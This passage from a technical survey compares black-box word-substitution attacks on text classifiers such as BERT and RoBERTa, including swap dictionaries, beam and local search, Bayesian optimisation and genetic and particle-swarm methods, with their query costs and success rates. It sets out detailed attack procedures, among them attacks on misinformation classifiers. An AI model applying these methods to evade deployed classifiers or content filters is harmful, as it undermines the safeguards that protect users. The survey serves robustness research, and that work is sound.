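Dynamic Select chooses $N$ by text length, using the value that needed the fewest queries on a validation set. It assumes that length predicts the best way to split a text. Used alone, it needed more queries than deletion ranking in 19 of 22 combinations of dataset and victim model, the same number in two and fewer in one. The values it learned for IMDB, Yelp and AG News were all 2, 3 or 6, so it never fell back on deleting words one at a time. Combining it with Hybrid Select worked better and cut queries against Llama 3 on IMDB to 415.

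### A dictionary of swaps

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, remove the ranking and the comparison of candidates from the attack itself. They first build a dictionary of swaps that tend to change how a model classifies film reviews, such as "brilliant" to "brainy". To build it, they take the 200 most frequent content words in IMDB, choose 100 reviews containing each word and attack those reviews repeatedly with a modified TextFooler.

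Each swap's score has four main parts. The score increases with how much the swap lowers the model's confidence, the swap's weight in a simple local model of the classifier, and the share of past trials in which it flipped a label. It decreases with how much the swap damages the text's meaning. Positive and negative reviews have separate dictionaries because swaps that work in one direction rarely work in reverse.

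To attack a new review, the method queries its label, then applies the highest-scoring swaps from the matching dictionary until the prediction flips or it has tried 30. It then undoes any unnecessary swaps. Much like BufferSearch, it assumes that harmful swaps stay harmful in new texts, but it relies on this assumption from the first query.

Against BERT on IMDB, the attack averaged 27.49 queries and succeeded on 99.70% of reviews, after 2,000 earlier attacks had refined the scores. E2A, an older method that learns word importance from a separate collection of texts, averaged 39.26 queries and succeeded on 99.36%. Five readers gave the edited reviews their original label 95.6% of the time on average, although some found the writing "clunky".

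These averages leave out the queries needed to build the dictionary. Enhos and colleagues describe 100 successful attacks on each of 100 reviews for each of 200 words, which makes two million successful attacks and at least as many queries. An attacker who sent them all to the victim model would almost certainly be noticed. In a more realistic test, the dictionary came from a similar model. Without any refinement from earlier attacks, the method averaged 31.22 queries and still succeeded on 97.73% of reviews. Its scope is narrower than that of the other methods, since the researchers tested it only on sentiment in English film reviews.

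The comparison with TextFooler is doubtful. It reports an average of 106.73 queries for TextFooler on IMDB, about half the number of words in an average review. Ranking the words alone should take more queries than that, so the comparison may count queries differently or use shorter texts.

### Savings by text length

Even without that figure, reported query counts for TextFooler against BERT on IMDB range from 694 in the tests of Lv and colleagues to 1,134 in the original paper. Query savings are therefore comparable only within one set of experiments. In the next table, the first two methods attack BERT and are compared with TextFooler. Hybrid Select attacks DistilBERT and is compared with deletion ranking using WordNet synonyms. MultiNLI is an entailment dataset, and the attack on it changed only the first sentence of each pair.

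| Method | Dataset | Average words | Queries, baseline → method | Change in queries | Success rate, baseline → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and hashing | MultiNLI | 21 | 113 → 100 | −12% | 85.9% → 86.2% |
| | Yelp | 152 | 810 → 546 | −33% | 94.6% → 93.2% |
| | IMDB | 215 | 1,130 → 750 | −34% | 98.8% → 98.4% |
| BufferSearch | MR | 20 | 145 → 86 | −40% | 89.5% → 88.4% |
| | Yelp | 152 | 502 → 347 | −31% | 99.4% → 98.0% |
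| | IMDB | 215 | 694 → 502 | −28% | 87.7% → 87.1% |
| Hybrid Select, three segments | Rotten Tomatoes | 20 | 50 → 38 | −24% | 78% → 77% |
| | AG News | 43 | 153 → 138 | −10% | 73% → 72% |
| | Yelp | 157 | 329 → 346 | +5% | 98% → 98% |
| | IMDB | 215 | 425 → 392 | −8% | 99% → 98% |

Ranking words with attention and hashing saves a larger share of queries on long texts than on short ones. One likely reason is that this method queries the model about a word only if at least one candidate replacement passes the filters, while TextFooler deletes each word in turn, which takes hundreds of queries on a long review.

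BufferSearch shows the opposite pattern because it still queries the model once per word to build the full ranking. These ranking queries make up about 14% of TextFooler's total on MR but 31% on IMDB, so pruning the candidates affects a smaller share of the total on long texts. BufferSearch still saves more queries per review on IMDB (192) than on MR (58).

Against DistilBERT, this version of Hybrid Select made its largest proportional saving in queries on the 20-word reviews, and on Yelp it used more queries than the baseline. Belde and colleagues had expected it to do best on long texts instead, because deletion ranking needs the most queries there.

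The dictionary should save the most queries on long texts, since it never tests every word and tries at most 30 swaps. It uses 27 to 31 queries on IMDB, where ranking the words of an average review by deletion takes 215 queries alone. Ranking a 20-word review takes only 20 queries, so the dictionary would save much less there.

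## Beam search, local search and what can be proved

Greedy search with a fixed ranking misses words that matter only in combination. Other search methods use queries to find such combinations, by retesting the remaining words after each replacement or by revising earlier choices.

### Full greedy search and beam search

Full greedy search does without a ranking. At each step it queries the text with every candidate for every word it has not yet changed, and keeps the single replacement that raises the score most. It stops when the prediction flips or no words are left. With $W$ replaceable words and $T$ candidates for each, the first step takes $W \cdot T$ queries and the next takes $(W-1) \cdot T$, so replacing $k$ words takes

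$$T \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (W - j)$$

queries. For 20 words with 8 candidates each, four replacements take 592 queries, compared with 52 for greedy search with a ranking. Replacing every word would take 1,680. The worst case grows with the square of the text length, whereas the cost of a ranked search grows in proportion to it.

Rescanning alone doesn't help in the three-word review, where the attack still starts with A and ends up changing all three words.

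At each step, beam search extends each of its $b$ partly edited texts by one more replacement, pools the results and keeps the best $b$. A beam of one is full greedy search, and a beam of $b$ needs up to about $b$ times as many queries.

With a beam of two, the attack on the three-word review keeps A (0.30) and B (0.25) after the first step. Extending these gives AB (0.40), AC (0.38) and BC (0.60), and BC flips the prediction. The search replaces only two words and takes seven queries, including the original text, which is no more than greedy search needed. A beam of two always finds BC here because it drops only one of the three single-word edits, so it keeps B or C. In a longer text, both B and C could fall outside the beam.

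Yoo and colleagues measured how much rescanning and wider beams help when the search space stays fixed. The table shows some of their results against BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Search method | MR, HowNet candidates | Yelp, WordNet candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 53.6% (59) | 54.3% (238) |
| Full greedy | 78.6% (214) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam of 4 | 80.6% (392) | 65.9% (5,033) |
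| Beam of 8 | 81.2% (632) | 67.3% (9,674) |

Across two datasets and three sources of candidates, switching from a deletion ranking to full greedy search added between 1.3 and 25 percentage points. Widening the beam from one to eight added between 1.2 and 6.4 points. The switch to full greedy search made the larger difference in four of the six cases. Both methods need many queries on long texts. On Yelp, a beam of eight used about 40 times as many as the deletion ranking.

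### BeamAttack

BeamAttack avoids quadratic growth in queries by working through the words in a fixed order of importance. It starts with the most important word, tries its candidate replacements in every text in the beam, and keeps the ten best results before moving to the next word. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to text length times beam size.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) points out that when a beam search handles one word at a time, keeping poor texts early on weakens every later step. Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by selecting from the previous step's texts as well as the new ones, so the attack can leave a word unchanged when replacing it doesn't help.

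Beam search can still change more words than necessary, as the three-word review shows. With a beam of two and the order A, B, C, the attack keeps A and AB after the second word, because B alone scores less than either. It then replaces C and flips the prediction with all three words changed. A beam of three would have kept B and found BC, which changes only two words.

Against BERT on MR, BeamAttack succeeded on 97.9% of texts, compared with 90.5% for TextFooler and 92.5% for particle swarm optimisation. It used 650 queries on average, compared with 114 for TextFooler and 5,125 for particle swarm. It replaced 9.7% of words, fewer than TextFooler (20.9%) and particle swarm (11.9%). On SNLI, however, it replaced 13.8%, twice as many as BAE.

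The higher success rate seems to come mostly from the candidates rather than the beam. In a separate test on MR, widening the beam from one to ten raised the success rate from 89.0% to 92.6% and the number of queries from 101 to 516. Adding BERT's candidates to those from word vectors raised the success rate from 89.0% to 95.3% with only 39 more queries.

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended the attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Their version can delete a word as well as replace or keep it. It collects several successful texts, usually ten, and returns the one that an automatic measure rates closest in meaning to the original. It can also rank words with LIME, which perturbs a text many times and fits a simple model of how each word affects the prediction.

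They tested it on five misinformation tasks. The next table compares it with BERT-Attack when both attack an adversarially trained version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack: success (queries) | Extended BeamAttack: success (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News bias | 314 | 67% (1,782) | 100% (4,597) |
| Propaganda | 22 | 32% (118) | 97% (10,287) |
| Fact checking | 47 | 79% (164) | 100% (499) |
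| Rumours | 146 | 41% (952) | 87% (15,458) |
| COVID-19 misinformation | 43 | 68% (198) | 100% (6,491) |

The paper's abstract claims a success rate above 99%, but its analysis gives 97.16% over all tasks and victim models. The attack can use over 10,000 queries on a 22-word propaganda text. Many of these queries improve the quality of the altered text rather than the success rate. On 30 propaganda texts, a beam of 20 succeeded every time with 1,334 queries. A beam of 100, which also tried more candidates per word, used 16,500 queries and raised the average meaning score from 0.56 to 0.63.

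LIME usually increased the number of queries too. In a fact-checking test against BERT, it raised queries from 733 to 5,520 and slightly improved the quality of the texts. On rumours, it raised queries from 5,947 to 16,343, and the success rate fell from 90% to 70%.

The researchers entered an earlier version of the attack in a 2024 competition, where human readers judged that only 7% of its sampled texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense, such as "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". All the sampled texts came from the fact-checking task, and almost all targeted RoBERTa. The extended attack's best automatic meaning score against RoBERTa, 0.84, was on this same task.

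Fazla and colleagues blame the deletions and the candidates from a masked language model. A stronger search makes this worse if the search space allows bad edits, because it is better at finding the edit that most changes the classifier's output.

### Choosing substitutes as a set problem

Full greedy search and beam search never undo a replacement, though beam search keeps alternatives in case an early choice turns out badly. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed a method that can undo replacements, and asked how close to the best possible score it is guaranteed to come.

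They start by treating an attack as the choice of a set. Let $B_i$ be the candidate set for position $i$, and let $V$ contain all the candidates for all positions. Each candidate carries a label for its position, so the same word at two positions counts as two items. An edited text then corresponds to a set $S$ of items from $V$, and the task is

$$\max_{S \subseteq V} f(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S \cap B_i| \leq 1 \text{ for every } i$$

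where $f(S)$ is the score of the edited text. The constraint says that a position can hold at most one substitute. Mathematicians call a rule of this form, which divides items into groups and limits how many one may take from each, a partition matroid constraint.

Maximising an arbitrary function under such a constraint is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists. The realistic goal of a practical search method is therefore a good approximation.

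### Local search

The method of Liu and colleagues starts from the unedited text and considers three kinds of change at each step:

- insertion, which replaces a word that is still in its original form
- deletion, which restores an original word
- exchange, which removes one substitute and puts in another

Local search repeatedly makes the single change that raises the score most. It stops when the prediction flips or when it reaches a local optimum, a text that no single change can improve. If only insertions were allowed, it would be full greedy search.

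In the three-word review, local search first inserts A and then B, like greedy search. From AB (0.40) it can insert C to get ABC (0.55), delete either substitute, or exchange one of them for C. The best option is to exchange A for C, which gives BC (0.60) and flips the prediction with two words changed. If the rules allow only two replacements, the search can still make this exchange but cannot insert C. By the time it reaches BC, it has queried all eight versions of the text, so in a space this small it saves no queries over exhaustive search.

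This exchange affects two positions, which the formal definition allows. The paper's own example only exchanges one substitute for another at the same position, such as "like" for "favor" as a replacement for "love". The stated limit on queries per step, which is proportional to $|V|$, fits this narrower version, since exchanges between positions would multiply the number of options by the number of words already replaced. Under the narrower version, the search would go from AB to ABC and stop. If it continued after the prediction flipped, it would reach BC by deleting A.

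If every step must raise the score by at least some small amount $\epsilon$, the search can take at most $1/\epsilon$ steps, because the score cannot exceed 1. The total number of queries is therefore also limited, to at most a constant multiple of $|V|/\epsilon$.

### Submodularity

Proofs about greedy and local search usually rely on diminishing returns. A function $f$ is submodular if, whenever $X \subseteq Y$ and $e$ is an item outside $Y$,

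$$f(X \cup \{e\}) - f(X) \;\geq\; f(Y \cup \{e\}) - f(Y)$$

In an attack, this means that a replacement raises the score at least as much in a lightly edited text as it does after further edits. If this always held, two replacements made together would never raise the score by more than the sum of their separate gains, and early choices would do little harm to a greedy search.

The score in the three-word review violates the definition. Take $X$ as the empty set, $Y$ as the set containing only B, and $e$ as C. In the original text, replacing C raises the score from 0.05 to 0.15, a gain of 0.10. After B is replaced, replacing C raises the score from 0.25 to 0.60, a gain of 0.35.

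Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that submodularity holds for some neural text classifiers under simplifying assumptions. When it holds, greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. If the best possible score were 0.9, greedy search would reach at least 0.57, enough to flip the prediction in a task with two labels.

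The scores of ordinary classifiers are rarely submodular. Liu and colleagues checked 100 texts from each of three datasets, AG News, SST-2 and IMDB, with a different victim model for each. Only one of the 300 texts, from SST-2, had a submodular score. The test is strict because even a tiny violation counts. In their worked example, with BERT on IMDB, a swap raised the probability of the target label by 2.9 millionths when made before another swap and by 4.8 millionths when made after it. The count therefore doesn't measure how badly typical texts violate submodularity.

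### What the bounds guarantee

Liu and colleagues use the submodularity index to cover scores that are not submodular. For pairs of replacements, the index is the sum of their separate gains minus their joint gain, in the worst case over all pairs and starting texts. In the three-word review, the worst case is applying B and C to the original text. Their separate gains add up to 0.30 and their joint gain is 0.55, so the index is −0.25.

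The general bound applies to any local optimum. Twice the local optimum's score plus the score of the complementary set (every item the search did not choose) is at least the best possible score minus a penalty. The penalty grows as the index becomes more negative and as the number of candidates and replacements increases.

That second dependence can make the bound too loose to rule anything out. Suppose a text has 20 replaceable words with 8 candidates each, and the local optimum and the best attack each replace four words but share no replacements. The formula then multiplies the index by about 620, so even an index of −0.002 gives a penalty above 1.2, which is larger than any possible score.

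For a submodular score there is no penalty, and either the local optimum or its complement reaches at least a third of the best possible score. The algorithm returns the better of the two if both are valid texts. If some word has more than two candidates, the complement contains at least two substitutes for that word and isn't a valid text. Liu and colleagues give such a complement a score of zero, so the local optimum reaches at least half of the best possible score.

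This last step has a gap. Suppose a word has three candidates and the set contains the first. Adding the second makes the set invalid, so its score drops to zero. But if the set contains the first and third, its score is already zero, and adding the second changes nothing. Unless the original score was zero, the drop is larger for the smaller set, which violates submodularity. The condition that produces the one-half guarantee therefore conflicts with the submodularity that the guarantee assumes.

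Even if these guarantees hold, they do not ensure a successful attack. In a task with two labels, the score must pass 0.50 to flip the label. If the best possible score is 0.9, half of it is 0.45, which is too low. No score exceeds 1, so half of the best score can never pass 0.50.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the general bound with one SST-2 sentence, for which they tried every possible edit. The bound was very close to 0.5, and local search nearly reached the optimum. They conclude that local search will "almost surely" find an adversarial example in this case. It did find one, but a bound just at the threshold doesn't explain why, so the evidence for local search comes from experiments.

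### Local search in 26 scenarios

Liu and colleagues replaced only the search methods in five published attacks, keeping the original candidates, constraints and goals. They tested 26 combinations of task and victim model on almost 76,000 correctly classified inputs of 10 to 100 words. They counted an attack as failed if it changed more than 25% of the words.

The table gives examples, with the average number of queries in brackets. Morpheus, one of the five attacks, changes the inflections of words in the order they appear in the text. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset.

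| Dataset and victim model | Original search method | Original result | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | particle swarm | 76.39% (2,151) | 76.43% (233) |
| IMDB, BERT | particle swarm | 94.78% (5,375) | 94.16% (4,332) |
| SNLI, small neural network | genetic algorithm | 33.77% (2,989) | 42.81% (128) |
| MR, BERT | TextFooler's ranking | 78.59% (128) | 92.94% (614) |
| SNLI, BERT | TextFooler's ranking | 88.90% (69) | 95.85% (279) |
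| AG News, character-level network | PWWS's ranking | 74.33% (75) | 82.62% (165) |
| SQuAD (answerable), BERT | Morpheus's text order | 18.27% (32) | 24.99% (49) |

Local search had the higher success rate in 25 scenarios, all except BERT on IMDB with particle swarm. Its main advantage over the population methods, which evolve many edited texts at once, was using fewer queries. It cut queries about tenfold or more in the three SNLI scenarios, but by as little as 19% on IMDB. A smaller saving on longer texts is to be expected, since local search rescans the whole text at every step.

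Local search used more queries than attacks that visit each word once, and it succeeded more often. The paper's text reports a largest gain of 9.04 percentage points, but its results for BERT on MR show a gain of 14.35 points. Attacks that visit each word once cannot use extra queries in the same way, because they stop at the end of their list.

Liu and colleagues also ran full greedy search in the six particle swarm scenarios. Deletion and exchange, the steps that undo earlier choices, added less than one percentage point to its success rate in five of them. In the sixth, BERT on IMDB, they raised the success rate from 91.21% to 94.16%. They increased queries by 6% to 42%.

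Full greedy search alone succeeded on 75.78% of SNLI texts against BERT with 174 queries, almost matching particle swarm's success rate with less than a tenth of the queries. For most texts, then, rescanning accounts for nearly all of the search's success. Words like A in the toy review, which look best at first but later hinder the attack, either are uncommon or rarely prevent success.

Local search and particle swarm produced about equally valid texts, as expected, since both searched the same space. Three volunteers labelled 100 adversarial examples from each method against BERT on SST-2. Their majority vote matched the correct label for 78% of the texts from local search, 79% of those from particle swarm and 87% of unedited texts.

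### Bayesian optimisation

All these methods choose each query using only the scores of the texts they currently hold. Bayesian optimisation instead uses the scores of earlier queries to build a surrogate, a statistical model of the victim model's score that takes little compute to run, and uses it to choose each new query. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) applied Bayesian optimisation to text in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*.

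Their surrogate is a Gaussian process. For any text that the attack hasn't queried, it predicts a score and says how uncertain the prediction is. It bases the prediction mostly on similar texts whose scores it already knows. The similarity of two texts $s$ and $s'$ with words $w_i$ and $w_i'$ is

$$K(s, s') = \sigma^2 \prod_i \exp\left(-\frac{\mathbb{1}[w_i \neq w_i']}{\beta_i}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale. Each position has its own parameter $\beta_i$. If $\beta_i$ is small, changing the word at that position makes the texts very dissimilar, so the surrogate expects their scores to differ. The attack fits these parameters to its past queries and keeps updating them. In effect it learns which words matter during the search, instead of spending a query per word to find out beforehand.

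The attack then looks for the text with the largest expected improvement, which is

$$\text{EI}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(g(s) - g^*,\, 0)\right]$$

where $g(s)$ is the uncertain score of $s$ and $g^*$ is the best score so far. For example, suppose $g^*$ is 0.44. One untested text has a predicted score of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected improvement is about 0.011 for the first and 0.023 for the second. The attack prefers the second, although its predicted score is lower, because it has a better chance of a large gain.

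For each block of text, the procedure is as follows:

1. Query some random edits.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Among texts one word away from the best text so far, find the 100 with the largest expected improvement.
4. Query four of these, chosen to differ from one another, and return to step 2.

Fitting a Gaussian process to $n$ queries takes time proportional to $n^3$, and a long text has too many combinations for the surrogate to learn about at once. Lee and colleagues therefore split texts into blocks of 40 words and fit the surrogate to a limited, varied selection of past queries. They order the blocks by how much deleting each one changes the score. This takes seven queries for an average IMDB review in their sample, compared with more than 240 for deleting each word in turn.

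Once the prediction flips, the attack uses the surrogate to look for nearby adversarial examples with fewer replaced words, and stops after a set number of queries without progress.

Lee and colleagues used 500 texts per dataset to compare the method with earlier attacks. In each comparison, both attacks had the same candidates. The results below are for BERT.

| Earlier attack | Dataset | Success rate, earlier → Bayesian | Queries, earlier → Bayesian |
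|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | AG News | 57.1% → 77.4% | 367 → 217 |
| PWWS | IMDB | 97.6% → 99.6% | 1,672 → 449 |
| TextFooler | MR | 89.2% → 95.7% | 115 → 67 |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 99.1% → 99.6% | 712 → 339 |
| Attention and hashing | IMDB | 96.3% → 98.9% | 557 → 372 |
| Particle swarm | MR | 90.9% → 90.9% | 6,299 → 403 |

The Bayesian attack also replaced fewer words in all these comparisons. These averages can mislead, because each attack's perturbation rate covers only the texts on which it succeeded. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared the Bayesian attack with PWWS on the AG News texts where both succeeded. The Bayesian attack used 154 queries and replaced 14.0% of the words, while PWWS used 311 queries and replaced 17.8%.

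On MR, local search and Bayesian optimisation both succeeded more often than TextFooler's ranking. Local search used almost five times as many queries as TextFooler, while Bayesian optimisation used 42% fewer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and limits on changes, but it suggests that a search doesn't have to rescan the text to find combinations that a fixed ranking misses.

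The surrogate takes computing time that query counts don't include. This matters less when the victim model is slow. Against XLNet-large, which is larger than BERT, the Bayesian attack found adversarial examples on Yelp in less time than PWWS.

The attack can use most of its queries to reduce the number of changes rather than to flip the prediction. With WordNet candidates against BERT on MR, it averaged 94 queries with the final reduction and 25 without it, with a success rate of 88.3% in both cases. PWWS used 143 queries and succeeded on 82.0%. An attacker with a small query budget could stop at the first success and accept a text with more replaced words.

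## Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation

Population methods keep a few dozen edited texts and mix their words to create new ones, whereas beam search keeps several but never combines them. The two best-known population methods are the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues and the particle swarm attack of Zang and colleagues.

### The genetic attack

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues targets a specific wrong label. The fitness of an edited text is the probability the victim model gives that label. When there are only two labels, this equals the score used so far.

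The basic operation is mutation, which changes one word. The attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors. It then queries the victim model with each of up to four candidate replacements and inserts the one with the highest fitness.

The full attack runs as follows:

1. Mutate the original text 60 times to create a population of 60 texts, each with one word replaced.
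2. Find the fittest text. If the model gives it the target label, stop.
3. Copy the fittest text unchanged into the next generation.
4. Draw two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
5. Create a child by taking each word from either parent with equal probability. This is crossover.
6. Mutate the child. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the new generation has 60 texts, then return to step 2.

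The attack gives up after 20 generations.

In the three-word review, suppose the first generation has 20 copies each of A (0.30), B (0.25) and C (0.15). Neither B nor C changes the first word, so their children don't either. A child of B and C inherits each parent's replacement with probability one half, so a quarter of these children are BC, which scores 0.60 and flips the prediction. About 15% of the selected parent pairs are B with C, so roughly 4% of all children are BC before mutation. A generation of 59 children therefore has about a 90% chance of including at least one BC.

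The genetic attack also ranks A first, but unlike greedy search, it keeps B and C in the population. Mutation alone could also find BC by replacing C in a text that already has B. Crossover should matter more in long texts, where one parent may have useful replacements in the first sentence and the other in the last.

The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews of up to 100 words against a small recurrent network, and it replaced 14.7% of the words. In one review it changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made three other replacements. The model's prediction went from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8%. On SNLI the attack succeeded on 70% of texts. The sentences it could edit averaged nine words, and the 25% limit on changes allows only two replacements in a sentence of that length.

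To test whether the population helped, Alzantot and colleagues also applied mutation repeatedly to a single text. This succeeded on only 52% of the IMDB reviews and replaced 19% of the words. However, this baseline is weak because it picks words almost at random rather than by importance. Yoo and colleagues later found that beam search usually outperformed the genetic algorithm while using fewer queries.

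The volunteers who labelled the edited reviews also rated how much each one differed from the original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

### Later genetic variants

Mutation looks up neighbours of the word currently in the text, which may itself be a replacement. A position that mutates several times can drift far from the original word, even if every step is short. The improved genetic algorithm of Wang, Jin and He (2019) limits how many times the search can replace the word at each position. The TextAttack library's default limit is five, which still allows drift.

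Singh and colleagues describe two other variants. One is faster and came from work on interval bound propagation, which trains models whose predictions provably withstand a set of allowed substitutions. The other, from 2021, finds influential words by deleting each word in turn, as TextFooler does. It replaces all the influential words in its starting population, and its fitness function also rewards similarity to the original text.

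### The particle swarm attack

Particle swarm optimisation, inspired by flocks of birds, normally searches a continuous space. Each particle has a position and a velocity. At every step, its velocity shifts towards the best position it has found and the best position any particle has found.

In the version of Zang and colleagues, a position is a sentence. The velocity has one number per word, which sets how likely that word is to change. An attacker cannot subtract one word from another as the usual formula requires, so the new formula only compares them:

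$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1-\omega)\left[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)\right]$$

Here $x_d$ is the particle's current word at position $d$, and $p_d$ and $g_d$ are the words at that position in the particle's own best text and the swarm's best text. The function $I$ equals 1 if its two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The inertia weight $\omega$ controls how much of the old velocity remains and falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search.

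The attack proceeds in five steps:

1. Create 60 particles by replacing one random word of the original text in each, and give them random velocities.
2. Record each particle's best text and the swarm's best text. Stop if the model gives any text the target label.
3. Update the velocities.
4. With some probability, move each particle towards its own best text, copying the word at position $d$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-v_d})$. Then do the same with the swarm's best text.
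5. Mutate some of the particles by replacing one more word, and return to step 2.

The probability of moving towards a particle's own best text falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over 20 iterations, while the probability of moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore explore separately at first and gather later. A move copies unedited words as well as replacements, so it can undo earlier changes. The probability of mutation is one minus twice the share of words changed. A text with 20% of its words changed has a 60% chance of mutating, and mutation stops once half its words have changed.

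The published velocity formula probably has a sign error. It raises the velocity where the particle already matches the best texts, even though copying a word there changes nothing. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (Huang and Chen, 2024) adapts the attack to Chinese and uses the opposite sign. With an old velocity of zero and an inertia weight of 0.8, a word that differs from both best texts has a 40% chance of changing under the published formula and a 60% chance with the opposite sign.

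TextAttack's code also uses the opposite sign from the published formula. But a user asked on GitHub whether the library passes the particle and the best text to the move function in the wrong order. If it does, the two reversals cancel out and the library's behaviour matches the formula.

### Why the swarm needs so many queries

Zang and colleagues describe mutation as a random replacement, but TextAttack's version first queries every candidate at every word that it may still change and finds the best one for each word. It then picks one of these words at random, with probabilities proportional to the gains in score. In the three-word review, a particle at B can gain 0.15 by adding A or 0.35 by adding C, so it moves to BC 70% of the time.

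Yoo and colleagues give the cost of both population methods. With $p$ texts, $g$ iterations, $W$ words and $T$ candidates per word, the number of queries grows in proportion to

$$g \cdot p \cdot T \;\text{ (genetic)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad g \cdot p \cdot W \cdot T \;\text{ (swarm)}$$

For 60 texts, 20 iterations, 20 words and 8 candidates, these upper limits come to 9,600 and 192,000 queries. Most attacks succeed long before the last iteration, so the averages are far lower. In the local search experiments, the swarm averaged a few thousand queries.

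The library also includes LEAP, a later swarm variant. TextAttack's version always makes the single best replacement when it mutates, instead of choosing among words at random. It also scales the probabilities in each move to add up to one, so an average move copies about one word.

Huang and Chen changed the score instead. Their attack replaces Chinese words through chains of associations, such as a translation followed by a similar-sounding word, and divides the usual score by the total length of the chains. This favours edits that readers can decode, but it can also favour edits that don't work. If each replacement in the three-word review counted as one link, A alone and BC would tie at 0.30, although only BC flips the prediction.

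### Separating the sememes from the swarm

Zang and colleagues combined their particle swarm search with candidate words from HowNet and compared this attack with the genetic attack and PWWS. They also tested every combination of the three search methods and three candidate sources. The table gives success rates against BERT on 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Candidates | Search method | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
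|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors and language model | genetic (the original attack) | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| | PWWS's ranking | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| | swarm | 93.6% | 74.4% | 53.1% |
| WordNet | genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| | PWWS's ranking (the original attack) | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| | swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet | genetic | 93.6% | 74.4% | 53.1% |
| | PWWS's ranking | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
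| | swarm (the new attack) | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

Zang and colleagues credit their attack's success to both the swarm search and the HowNet substitutions. But their results for the swarm with word vectors and for the genetic algorithm with HowNet are identical on all three datasets and in all three tests against a recurrent network, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error. The WordNet results are safer for comparing the two search methods, and there the swarm beats the genetic algorithm by only 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points.

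With particle swarm optimisation, switching from WordNet to HowNet candidates added 2.5 points on IMDB, 10.3 on SST-2 and 16.3 on SNLI. On short texts, the choice of candidates therefore mattered more than the choice between the swarm and the genetic algorithm. With HowNet candidates, the swarm beat PWWS's ranking by 12.6 to 18.2 points but used many more queries.

Zang and colleagues also varied the population size and the number of iterations. Particle swarm optimisation beat the genetic algorithm at every setting, especially the small ones, and they conclude that it is more efficient. But one swarm iteration can use many times as many queries as one genetic iteration, so the two methods may use very different numbers of queries over the same number of iterations.

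### Quality and validity

On IMDB, the new attack replaced 3.7% of the words, compared with 7.4% for the genetic attack and 4.5% for PWWS. It increased grammatical errors by 1.6%, while the other two each increased them by over 4%. Most of this improvement seems to come from the sememes. PWWS's ranking with HowNet candidates replaced 4.0% of the words and increased errors by 1.8%, and on SNLI it replaced fewer words than the swarm did. This comparison puts the swarm at a disadvantage, though, because its averages include harder texts on which the ranking failed.

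In the crowd-worker test on SST-2, workers gave the original label to 72.0% of the new attack's examples against BERT, 74.5% of the genetic attack's and 66.5% of PWWS's. The differences between attacks were not statistically significant, but all three figures were significantly lower than the figure for unedited sentences. Workers' ratings of how natural the texts sounded did not differ significantly between any attack and the originals.

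Multiplying each attack's success rate by its share of valid examples gives a rough estimate of how often it finds an adversarial example that keeps the original label. The new attack still leads on this estimate, with 66%, compared with 49% for the genetic attack and 43% for PWWS.

By the same calculation, a higher success rate doesn't always mean more valid adversarial examples. When Zang and colleagues loosened the genetic attack's limits on word distance and language model rank, its success rate on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of valid examples fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. The estimated share of attacks that were both successful and valid therefore fell slightly, from 49% to 47%.

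### When crossover breaks a constraint

Crossover can produce a text that violates a constraint even though both parents satisfied it. Suppose a text may have at most four changes, and two parents each contain four replacements, with no positions in common. The child inherits each of the eight replacements with probability one half, so it exceeds the limit 36% of the time. The child can also fail a sentence similarity filter that both parents passed, because the filter depends on all the replacements together.

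Yoo and colleagues found that the original implementations of both population attacks skipped these checks when combining texts. An attack that skips them searches a larger space than its constraints allow, which makes comparisons with greedy search unfair. It may also waste queries on texts that later count as failures, because Alzantot and colleagues reject any result with too many changes.

TextAttack's genetic algorithm checks each child and, if the child fails, repeats the crossover up to 20 times. If no child passes, the algorithm keeps one of the parents at random. The library's particle swarm search also retries a failed move up to 20 times.

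### GAversary

Singh and colleagues' GAversary, from June 2026, has few constraints. It can replace any word except a stop word, and it does not check part of speech or sentence similarity. It chooses the word to replace uniformly at random, estimates a vector for that position from up to four words on each side, and takes the words with the nearest GloVe vectors as candidates. Like the earlier genetic attack, it uses the victim model's output to choose among the candidates, but each text in its starting population has up to five replacements instead of one.

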